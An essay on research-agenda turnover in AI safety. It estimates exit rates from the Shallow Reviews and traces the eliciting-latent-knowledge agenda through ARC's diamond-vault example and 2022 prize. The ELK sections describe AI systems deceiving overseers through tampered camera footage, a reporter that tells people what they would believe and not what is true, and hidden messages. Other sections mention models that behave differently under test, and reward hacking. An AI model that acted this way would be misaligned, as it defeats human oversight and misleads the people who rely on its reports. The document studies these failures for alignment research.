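# Research agenda turnover in AI safety and what it says about the field's maturity

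## Research agendas in AI safety and the argument from turnover

AI safety is the research field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives almost exactly that definition, but warns that researchers in practice use the label more narrowly. The narrow usage most relevant here comes from Arb Research, which produces an annual survey of the field called the Shallow Review. Arb takes AI safety to mean technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world, and its survey leaves out misuse, policy and security.

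Since about 2016, technical AI safety research has produced many agendas, and the groups that led several of the most prominent ones have since stopped backing them. Turnover is the rate at which a field drops its agendas and replaces them. High turnover could mean that AI safety keeps starting over, or it could be the ordinary trial and error of a young science.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the worry behind the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote before 2016 about advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into five technical problems: negative side effects (damage a system does on the way to its goal), reward hacking (earning a high training score by a shortcut the designers did not intend), scalable oversight (supervising a system when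 people can check only a fraction of its work), safe exploration (trying new actions without causing a disaster) and robustness to distributional shift (working properly on inputs unlike the training data). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise places the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to adopt AI systems.

### Alignment, language models and activations

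Much of this work is called alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions may be those of a developer, a user or a whole society, depending on context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives a similar definition and notes that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. Researchers can observe and score behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Good conduct in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, which gives researchers a reason to look inside the system as well.

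Most of the systems in question are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units ("neurons") arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent the input text. Each layer combines the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, and the last layer's output determines the next piece of text. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between units. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

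Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They differ with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. At a given layer, the activations for a given word form a vector, a list that can have thousands of entries. Nobody designed these numbers by hand, and they mean nothing to a person who reads them directly. Interpretability is the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. The term is also used for research that tries to improve this understanding.

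The simplest interpretability tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. Suppose the property is harmful intent in users' requests. Researchers collect some thousands of requests, label each one harmful or harmless, run them through the model and record the activation vector **a** at one chosen layer. The probe then computes

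p = σ(**w** · **a** + b)

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each entry of **a**. The dot product **w** · **a** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the probe changes only **w** and b, not the language model, until p is near 1 for the harmful requests and near 0 for the harmless ones.

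Probes take very little compute to run, since each reading is one weighted sum. An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information that tracks the label, but not that this information influences the model's answer. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies harmful intent in the examples, such as rude wording. Because probes are simple, they make a natural baseline, meaning an existing method that a new one must beat to be worth using.

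### What a research agenda is

The Shallow Review counts research agendas. Its *Methodology* page describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, with no neat mapping between them. The work in an agenda may be linked by a similar method, a similar aim, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The 2025 edition, which covers December 2024 to November 2025, sorts the field into about 70 agendas.

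Three of the agendas on that list come up repeatedly in arguments about turnover. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge look for ways to make a model's answers reflect the information encoded in it, rather than what a human evaluator would believe. Those working on sparse autoencoders train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, hoping each will match a concept a person can recognise. In activation steering, researchers try to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called the steering vector, to its activations while it runs.

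Agendas differ greatly in how centrally they are run, as the review's compilers admit. At one end they put the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, a tightly run effort to reverse-engineer networks into small interacting components. At the other is what they call iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs through further training. They guess that more than 500 full-time staff work on it across the industry, and describe it as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

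This spread affects how an agenda can end. A programme with a lead group can end with a single announcement, but iterative alignment has nobody who could announce its end, so it could only fade. Any list of dropped agendas will therefore lean towards those with a name, a founding document and a recognisable team. In the argument below, a dropped agenda is one that its main group has stopped or cut back sharply, whatever the reason and even if others carry on. Including agendas that others carry on matters for sparse autoencoders, since the 2025 review lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, more than under any other interpretability heading.

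The list's structure also changes between editions. Its compilers call the taxonomy specific to its year, and in 2025 they replaced the top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" work on a model's behaviour and "white-box" work on its internals. They also split and merged entries. An agenda can therefore disappear from the list because the compilers merged it with another, even if work on it continues. They put work they know to be inactive in a separate section headed "Graveyard".

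### The claim that the field has matured steadily

Steady maturation is the claim that a field's methods, standards and results improve and build on one another year by year. The case for it in AI safety since about 2016 is based on growth in papers, people and tools.

The number of AI safety papers has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It counted nine AI safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers), 370 in 2024, and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) examined a broader set of publications, those in the Scopus database from 1995 to June 2025, and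 found that about 82% had appeared in the last five years.

These counts show that the field has grown. They are weaker evidence that it builds on its earlier work, because a field that started afresh every two years would also publish more each year if enough people joined it. The conference analysis is also limited because it misses preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, and because its compilers present it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning. Most of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety world. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the analysts could check for 2026. Newcomers may bring better methods, but they may also know little of what earlier groups tried, which would make it harder for results to accumulate.

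Arb Research estimates that the number of people in the field grows by around 20% a year. Institutions have grown up around the field too. Bengio and colleagues drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which sets out how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable.

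Better tools are closer to what "maturing" ought to mean. *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, collects the views of researchers who think alignment is going better than they once feared. They credit, among other things, "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to test whether a remedy works, and methods for using weaker but trusted models to monitor stronger ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, values model organisms because they let researchers try, fail and try again. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

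Some of that optimism does not come from safety research, though. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, gives much of the credit to training on human text, which he thinks leaves models with a fair grasp of human values. AI companies adopted this method because it produced capable systems. If he is right, the problem got easier without the field necessarily getting better. Researchers in the same article also warn that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, remains untouched.

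The large joint assessments of 2026 are less optimistic. Casper and colleagues call AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field". Bengio and colleagues conclude that techniques for managing risk are "improving but insufficient", and report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Those who argue that the field is steadily maturing can accept all of this, since an immature field can still be maturing. But it is harder to call that progress steady if tests that once worked become less useful as models change.

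AI safety also has no agreed standard for measuring progress. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress, two questions from an earlier series of essays by the researcher Nora Ammann. It proposes formal rules, including that researchers should register their predictions in advance. Researchers would not still need to propose such rules if the field had agreed on what improvement would look like.

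Analyses disagree even about what the field used to study. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. In the LessWrong analysis, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs crafted to cause errors) was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. Small paper counts may explain much of the disagreement. The 2020 percentages in *Whose Safety?* would fit a total as low as 34 papers, of which six concerned agent foundations. A falling share is also poor evidence that researchers abandoned a topic, because its share can fall while the number of papers on it grows.

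### The argument from turnover

The argument against steady maturation has three premises.

1. AI safety researchers have often dropped prominent agendas.
2. A steadily maturing field would drop fewer.
3. The dropped agendas left little that later work uses.

The conclusion is that AI safety has not matured steadily since 2016.

Premise 1 is a matter of record, although the record depends on what counts as prominent and as dropped. In Premise 2, "fewer" has to mean fewer than in a field of the same age and size that was failing to mature. A raw count is meaningless without knowing roughly how many agendas such a field would drop.

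A field could drop agendas constantly and still mature, provided that later researchers reused the tools, results and negative findings instead of having to rediscover them. Premise 3 is that too little of this reuse, or accumulation, has happened. If premise 3 is true, it weakens the claim of steady maturation even if premise 2 is false, because "building on one another" is part of that claim. If premise 3 is false, the argument has to rest on the rate of turnover alone.

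People who favor the rival reading accept premise 1 but argue that a young field should try many ideas, test them quickly and drop most of them, because it does not yet know which will work. Low turnover would be the worrying sign, since it would suggest that researchers were ignoring evidence against their projects. On this reading, premise 2 is backwards, at least for a field's early years. Premise 3 also looks too narrow, because later work can use a clear demonstration that a method fails. Proponents sometimes call the field "preparadigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for fields with competing schools and no shared achievements to build on.

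The rival reading defends the field's health, which is slightly different from its steady maturation. A field can explore sensibly for ten years and still have few results. Someone who defends AI safety by pointing to its youth may concede part of the conclusion while rejecting the criticism it seems to imply.

The next five sections cover premise 1. The first sets out which agendas count as dropped and how many there have been, and the other four cover the cases: eliciting latent knowledge, sparse autoencoders, activation steering, and the agendas that ended because of staff changes, strategy or new kinds of model. The evidence on premise 2 is in two sections, one on Kuhn and the history of other fields and one on when switching early is the right policy. The section on what the dropped agendas left behind covers premise 3, mainly using the case histories.

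## Which agendas count as dropped, and how many have been

Premise 1 is that AI safety researchers have often dropped prominent agendas. Checking this requires a list of agendas, a rule for deciding when one has ended, and a count of those that have. The yearly Shallow Reviews provide the list. The rule is harder to settle because agendas end in very different ways.

### How agendas end

An agenda can disappear from view for at least seven reasons:

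- Results refuted it. Experiments showed that the method does not do what its supporters hoped.
- Researchers completed it. They answered their question and had no reason to go on.
- Another agenda absorbed it. The 2023 edition had separate entries for Open Agency Architecture and for provably safe systems, and under both an AI would have to prove an action safe before anyone carried it out. The 2024 edition has one entry for the two.
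- Somebody renamed it. The compilers of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) replaced the label "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment", because they think a name should be one that the people it covers would accept. Nobody's work changed.
- Its funders stopped paying.
- Its staff left.
- New AI systems made it irrelevant. The 2024 compilers expect this to happen to public tests of alignment, since developers will probably train future models on text that includes the tests.

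These endings differ in what they imply about the field's maturity. A refutation counts against the method, but can count in favour of the field that found the problem. Renaming an agenda is not evidence either way. A loss of staff or money may reflect an employer's priorities and leave the scientific question as open as before.

The compilers seldom give a reason for an ending, so anyone counting endings has to infer one, and people infer different things from the same event. OpenAI's Superalignment team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. In 2024 the compilers kept a live entry for this work at OpenAI and put only "the name" of the team in their Graveyard. A reader objected in the comments that the team itself was gone, because press coverage had described it as fully dissolved, its leaders had left, and the reader had seen no new OpenAI work towards its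 stated goal. One of the compilers replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work, and that the agenda was still being pursued elsewhere in the community. The reader accepted the second point and did not argue further.

One could code Superalignment as a loss of staff, a renaming, or an agenda that outlived its best-known team. It was a dropped agenda on the reader's account, but may not have been on the compiler's, because OpenAI was still doing the work under another name. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) leans towards the reader's account, noting that OpenAI has no named successor to the team.

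The 2024 Graveyard includes David Krueger's research group as "Krueger Lab Cambridge", while "Krueger Lab Mila" appears among the live entries. Someone counting entries in the two lists would record one dropped agenda and one new one, when Krueger had moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag cases where a model produces its answer in an abnormal way, went through the opposite change. Work on it continued, but apparently not at Redwood Research, the safety non-profit that had led it. The 2023 entry named five people at Redwood. The 2024 entry named two other people, and Redwood's own entry covered only its work on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its overseers.

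### The Shallow Reviews as a record

The Shallow Reviews are the most useful record for this purpose because they have tried to cover the whole field, agenda by agenda, three years in a row. The 2023 edition included any agenda its compiler had heard of, provided at least one person had recently worked on it. In 2024 the compilers started from that list and added agendas they found by searching preprints and conference papers. They also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and read the top 100 by votes and novelty. They describe their test for inclusion as "vibes: whether it seems relevant to us".

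The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. They use only public information, so an agenda that a company pursues in private can look dropped. They checked the 2025 edition more thoroughly. They collected over 3,000 links, used a language model to do a first sort, went through the results by hand, and then asked 50 technical researchers to review the parts they knew.

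Each edition since 2024 ends with two lists, one of agendas or organisations that are still active but published nothing that year, and the other called the Graveyard. According to the *Methodology* page, the compilers contacted people from most of the agendas they moved to these lists in 2025 to ask about work they might have missed, so the 2025 lists are better evidence than an absence of papers alone.

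The lists are hard to count, though, because they mix institutes, teams, projects and people, so the length of a Graveyard doesn't measure turnover. In 2024 the Graveyard included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one group's experiments on how language models interact, and 14 people listed under "Old-school OpenAI". That year's list of agendas without outputs included Anthropic's externalised reasoning oversight, which means supervising a model through the reasoning it writes out. In 2025 the Graveyard included about half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, and an effort called Science of Evals. Those active without outputs included the safety start-up Conjecture and two smaller organisations.

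The reviews also contain mistakes. Steven Byrnes, who works alone on the brain mechanisms behind human social instincts, pointed out that his agenda was in the 2023 review but missing from the 2024 one. He was still working on it, and the compilers restored the entry. In 2025 a commenter from the consultancy AE Studio reported that the three outputs listed under the company's heading had correct links but invented titles, which looked like the work of a language model. The commenter did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

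One compiler of the 2025 edition has since said that the team is thinking of updating the review in real time instead of once a year.

### An exit rate for the agendas of 2023

The reviews do not include an exit rate. The calculation below estimates one by following the 2023 entries across the three editions, and it depends on several judgement calls.

The 2023 edition has 49 summarised entries in its four thematic sections, not counting six on the mixed work of single organisations, such as Google DeepMind's alignment team. Activation engineering (the reviews' name for activation steering) appears twice, so there are 48 distinct agendas.

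An agenda counts as surviving if a later edition has an active entry that repeats its aim, or one that covers the same topic and takes over its outputs or leading researchers. Otherwise it has exited. Exiting is a stricter test than being dropped, because an agenda that its main group abandons still survives if somebody else takes it up.

Nine of the 48 agendas had no live entry in 2024, an exit rate of 19%. Of the 39 that remained, ten had no live entry in 2025, an exit rate of 26%. The table lists all 19.

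| Last live entry | Agenda | Aim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Language-model interactions | Study how several models behave together | In the 2024 Graveyard |
| 2023 | Externalised reasoning oversight | Make models reason in readable text, and supervise the text | No outputs in 2024; back in 2025 as chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 2023 | Algorithm interpretability | Find out whether some Google models learn from rewards within a single input | No live entry |
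| 2023 | Imitation learning | Train models on records of human behaviour | No live entry |
| 2023 | Measuring distribution shift | Build models that notice unfamiliar inputs | No live entry |
| 2023 | Concept extrapolation | Extend learned concepts safely to new settings | Its lead researcher reappears in 2025 under iterative alignment |
| 2023 | "Sharp left turn" project | Understand idealised goal-directed reasoning | No live entry |
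| 2023 | Disempowerment formalism | Define loss of power mathematically | No live entry |
| 2023 | Performative prediction | Remove a predictor's incentive to make its forecasts come true | No live entry |
| 2024 | Superalignment | Build an automated alignment researcher | No named successor at OpenAI |
| 2024 | Cyborgism | Pair human researchers closely with language models | No live entry |
| 2024 | Elicit | Improve researchers' reasoning and supervise how an AI works, not only its results | No live entry |
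| 2024 | Bowman and Perez's work at Anthropic | Train models to be truthful where people cannot check the answer | Both lead other teams at Anthropic |
| 2024 | EleutherAI interpretability | Build tools to study how training shapes a model | No live entry |
| 2024 | Leap | Sell interpretability tools | No live entry |
| 2024 | Causal foundations | Model agents' incentives with causal diagrams | DeepMind still has a team on causal incentives |
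| 2024 | Conjecture's cognitive emulation | Build systems that reason within humanlike limits | Active in 2025, without public outputs |
| 2024 | Question-answer counterfactual intervals | State an AI's goal entirely in mathematics | No live entry |
| 2024 | Boundaries | Formalise the separation between an agent and its environment | No live entry |

One of the 19 came back, which leaves 48 − 9 − 10 + 1 = 30 survivors. If r is a constant yearly exit rate, the surviving share after two years is (1 − r)². Setting this equal to 30/48 gives

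r = 1 − √(30/48) ≈ 0.21

or about 21% a year.

The result depends heavily on whether renamed agendas count as dropped. Only 12 of the 48 names from 2023 are still recognisable in the 2025 headings, among them control and activation engineering. If every lost name counts as an exit, r = 1 − √(12/48), or 50% a year. But 18 of the 36 lost names belong to agendas that continued under another heading. For example, social-instinct AGI became brainlike-AGI safety, and work by the researchers behind shard theory, which models an agent as a bundle of competing influences, was listed under methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. Counting names alone therefore makes turnover look more than twice as fast as it was.

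A third count adjusts for the compilers' 2025 reorganisation of the list, which made the agendas "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Entries tied to a particular organisation tended to lose their place. Four of the ten exits in the second year were entries of this kind (EleutherAI, Leap, Elicit, and Bowman and Perez), and causal foundations still has a team at DeepMind. Treating these five as survivors means 35 of 48 agendas survived, a drop rate of about 15% a year. That rate is probably too low, because some of the five may really have stopped.

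| How to count | Survivors after two years | Exit rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| A renamed or merged agenda has exited | 12 of 48 | 50% |
| A renamed or merged agenda survives | 30 of 48 | 21% |
| As above, and exits that the 2025 reorganisation may explain also survive | 35 of 48 | 15% |

The middle figure is the most defensible. Reclassifying one agenda changes it by a little over one percentage point, so counting Superalignment as a survivor would lower it to about 20%. Roughly a fifth of agendas exit each year, which is substantial enough to support the word "often" in premise 1.

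There is much less evidence that the dropped agendas were prominent, because most were small. The 2023 edition estimated staff numbers for six of the first nine agendas to be dropped, and those estimates add up to about 14 full-time people. The same edition estimated about 80 for the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Superalignment is the clear exception, with an estimated 10 to 50 people as late as 2024.

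The agendas people usually cite as evidence of turnover are not among the exits. Eliciting latent knowledge, activation steering and the interpretability programme that produced sparse autoencoders all survive. Premise 1 therefore conflates two kinds of agenda. Small agendas exit often and attract little notice, while a few large ones lose their leading groups but other groups continue the work. The exit rate is evidence about small agendas, but there are too few large ones for a rate to mean much, so their histories need to be read one by one.

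### Dropped agendas that are still busy

An agenda can keep producing research after losing its main group. Arb Research's 2025 edition lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, 15 for activation engineering and 9 for extracting latent knowledge. The edition has about 770 listings under 74 headings, with a median of between eight and nine per heading, so even the least productive of these three agendas is about average for the field. Only red-teaming, the practice of attacking models to find their weaknesses, has more listings than sparse coding, with 57.

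The review listed 17 outputs for sparse autoencoders in its 2024 edition and 44 a year later, about 2.6 times as many. Its total number of links rose from about 300 to about 800, or about 2.7 times as many. Sparse autoencoders therefore made up between 5% and 6% of the links in both years, so the agenda seems to have neither collapsed nor surged.

These counts are not a reliable sign of health. They include criticism, and a paper explaining why a team is giving up a method counts the same as one that extends it. Google DeepMind's 2025 list includes a report of negative results on sparse autoencoders whose title says the team is "deprioritising" them. Papers also take months to write and publish, so a year's output partly reflects decisions from the year before. Students and academic groups often take up a method after the group that made it famous has moved on, so the count can rise while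 the most experienced people are leaving.

Activation steering's share of links fell from about 4% in the 2024 edition to under 2% in 2025, at least partly because the compilers divided the same work more finely. Its own heading grew only from 12 outputs to 15, but the 2025 compilers also made separate headings for steering at run time (4 outputs), monitoring concepts inside a model (11) and shaping a model's character (13). Those headings include some work that the 2024 edition would have put under activation engineering.

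The division matters even more for eliciting latent knowledge. In 2023 a single entry for the theory group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, covered latent knowledge, formalising heuristic arguments and anomaly detection. In 2025 two headings descend from that entry. "Heuristic explanations" has 5 outputs and continues the group's mathematical work, while "extracting latent knowledge" has 9, mostly experiments on reading knowledge out of a model's activations. Whether the agenda was dropped depends on which heading one treats as its successor.

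### What pushes the rate up or down

The reviews grew partly because their compilers searched harder. They collected about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and explained the last jump by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." If links had grown only as fast as the number of people in the field, which Arb puts at around 20% a year, there would have been about 290 in 2025. Papers may have grown faster than staff, but a gap that large suggests that much of the increase came from searching. A more thorough search makes it easier to find a successor for an old agenda, which lowers the 2025 exit rate. It also picks up older agendas that had gone unnoticed and now look new, so the reviews are a poor guide to how fast new agendas replace old ones.

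The 2025 reorganisation raised the number of exits by removing entries that belonged to organisations, but it also created broad headings that could absorb several older agendas. The clearest example is "theory for aligning multiple AIs", which includes researchers from three 2023 entries on game theory, cooperation and hierarchies of agents. If one of those three agendas had ended, the broad heading would hide it.

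A taxonomy built around problems would produce an even lower rate. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, groups the field by the problem each line of work is trying to solve. Its scalable oversight category contains debate (two AIs argue and a person judges), iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers could abandon three of those methods and the category would remain. The Shallow Review gives debate and weak-to-strong generalisation separate headings, so abandoning either would count as an exit there. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer one level of detail, and finer divisions will always make turnover look higher.

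The most serious omission is probably ideas that failed early. The 2024 compilers say their unit leaves out exploratory research and "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". If a researcher tries an idea for three months, finds it does not work and never writes it up, no edition records it. An agenda that began after the 2023 edition and ended before the next would also be missing. Both omissions make the measured rate too low. They matter for judging how well the field explores, because one would hope to see many quick, low-effort failures in a young science.

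The reviews also cover only the years from 2023, while Premise 1 is about the years since 2016. The 48 agendas in the calculation were those still active when the reviews began, so it leaves out any that researchers dropped between 2016 and 2022. If new agendas are the most likely to fail, a group that includes many established ones will also have a lower exit rate than a group of the same size made up only of new ones. The calculation cannot show whether turnover has sped up or slowed down since 2016. The difference between the two yearly figures, 19% and 26%, doesn't settle this, because the 2025 reorganisation alone could account for it.

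Finally, an agenda may have no outputs for a year even though it hasn't been dropped. Externalised reasoning oversight had no outputs in 2024, but its successor had 17 in 2025. Some of the agendas that vanished in 2025 may return in the same way, so counts for the latest year will tend to overstate exits. Counts of organisations are also less reliable for the most recent year. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a reader noticed that growth seemed to flatten in 2025, and the reply was that the data stopped in September. Another reader thought that dozens of organisations doing some safety work were missing.

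### Counting papers instead

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers a second way to measure turnover that does not depend on anyone's list of agendas. The two analyses of safety papers by topic described earlier come closest to this, but both measure shares, which have the weakness already noted. One of them shows agent foundations close to extinction by 2025, yet Arb's 2025 edition lists ten outputs for it and ten more for natural abstractions, a neighbouring theory of how different minds come to form the same concepts. MIRI's agent foundations team had been in the Graveyard for a year by then, but the people who remained in the area were still publishing.

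The topics in these analyses are also too broad to stand in for agendas. Interpretability could keep a constant share of papers while researchers replaced every method in it. Calculating an exit rate from publications would require grouping papers by shared method or by which papers they cite, following each group from year to year, and setting a threshold below which a group counts as inactive. Citations would also show whether later papers used an inactive group's work, which the Shallow Reviews do not show. Premise 3 depends on this, and the exit rate doesn't measure it.

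## Eliciting latent knowledge, from prize contest to a theory of heuristic arguments

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) survives in the counts above only because two later headings can arguably be traced to it. Whether either really descends from ELK depends on what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out to do in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to make a model report facts that shape its predictions but that its human supervisors cannot see.

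### The diamond and the cameras

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's many sensors and mechanisms, which are too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

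This can go wrong even if nothing malfunctions. In some sequences the diamond disappears but the footage still looks perfect, perhaps because a burglar has swapped in a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and people who judge only the footage would approve. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a capable enough system might get around those too. They also thought it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI.

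To predict what the tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, so in that sense it "knows" about the theft. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Researchers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays honest in cases that people cannot judge.

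Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and converts it into human terms. It answers "no" if the predictor represents the diamond as gone.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe, and gives that answer.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted footage and a the actions. The translator computes T(z), and the simulator computes H(v, a). On every easy case T(z) = H(v, a), so both have the same training error. The translator and simulator give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the vault's owner needs the reporter. If the human labelers occasionally make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

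### Following one proposal to its failure

ARC's method was a game, played on paper, between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation in which that strategy would produce a bad reporter, including how the predictor works inside and how people reason. The builder then has to argue that the situation makes no sense or find a new strategy. The situation doesn't have to be likely, but the reporter has to give a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, about something the predictor has worked out.

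Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that methods suited to human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop replacements. They also thought that working through examples on paper would be faster than running experiments on messy real systems.

One of their proposals aims to improve the training labels. Instead of labelling footage made by a weak AI, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes nothing is wrong. The direct translator gets this example right, while a reporter that copies the observer now gets it wrong.

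The breaker answers with a more thorough human simulator. It uses the same human understanding of the world but checks for all 100 weaknesses, so it finds number 9. It makes a mistake only when the predictor misses the tampering, and the translator is wrong in those cases too, so the training data no longer favour the translator. If the AI later finds an attack based on physics that no human understands, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory through its transistors, the translator would report it, but the simulator would not, because it can only look for what humans know about.

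The builder can try to close that gap by having AI assistants teach people more about the world. The breaker replies that training a predictor may take far less computation than producing explanations people can follow, so the predictor could still know more than people do at any realistic compute budget.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also explored penalising features of the reporter itself. A penalty on complexity fails if the predictor's picture of the world is so large that translating it is more complicated than imitating a person. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because the translator could reuse work the predictor had already done. The researchers found a weakness in that idea too, but left it open for further research. They hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand much better what makes it difficult.

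### The 2022 prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far, a much lower bar than solving the problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The prizes came to $250,000, and the often-quoted total of $274,000 includes the honourable mentions.

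The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists a $20,000 award to Sam Marks for a strategy that requires the reporter to be continuous. If a burglar puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the whole movement fits between two frames, the direct translator would give almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. The human simulator would say the diamond was gone after each of the first nine attempts, but safe after the tenth. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

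ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse the facts it describes, so the honest translator's answers would also change abruptly.

The other main families of prize-winning ideas met a similar end:

| Strategy | Why it seemed promising | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers help a second AI | Honest answers carry useful information | The reporter hides messages in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon |
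| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | The simulator needs the predicted footage, while the translator can use earlier steps | It sometimes takes less information to settle what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression could remove the details needed to guess what people will believe | The best compression may itself work by simulating a person |
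| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's state, then check that its answers stay plausible | A false reporter should give itself away | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person who has been told about it |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each honest reporter needs only a small update | A predictor may start to use a wholly new way of predicting, for which simulating a person is simpler than translating |

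The judges found some new ideas and tricks among the entries, but most of the entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. The proposals converged more than the judges had expected. That could mean ARC had mapped the problem well, or that the entrants were thinking along the same lines because they had all read the same report.

No strategy in the contest survived the counterexamples of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but the contest did not show that the winning ideas would fail in practice. ARC judged them by reasoning about hypothetical systems, and some of its counterexamples needed further pessimistic assumptions. ARC was unsure, for instance, whether the counterexample to compression was computationally feasible. Someone who wanted a method that usually works could reasonably have pursued several of the winners.

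### Heuristic arguments

ARC's next idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, avoids the choice between reporters. Suppose researchers could state, in a form a computer can check, that the predicted footage normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. They could then check whether the same reason explains a new prediction. If it doesn't, something abnormal, such as a fake screen, may be producing the picture. This approach requires a mathematical account of what counts as an explanation.

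A strict proof is too much to ask of something as complicated as a large neural network. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, proposed a weaker standard, based on how mathematicians make educated guesses. If nobody knows of any connection between two quantities X and Y, the default estimate is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

where E stands for the average value. They illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N.

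Further arguments can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning fails badly for x and x + 1, because one of the two is always even.

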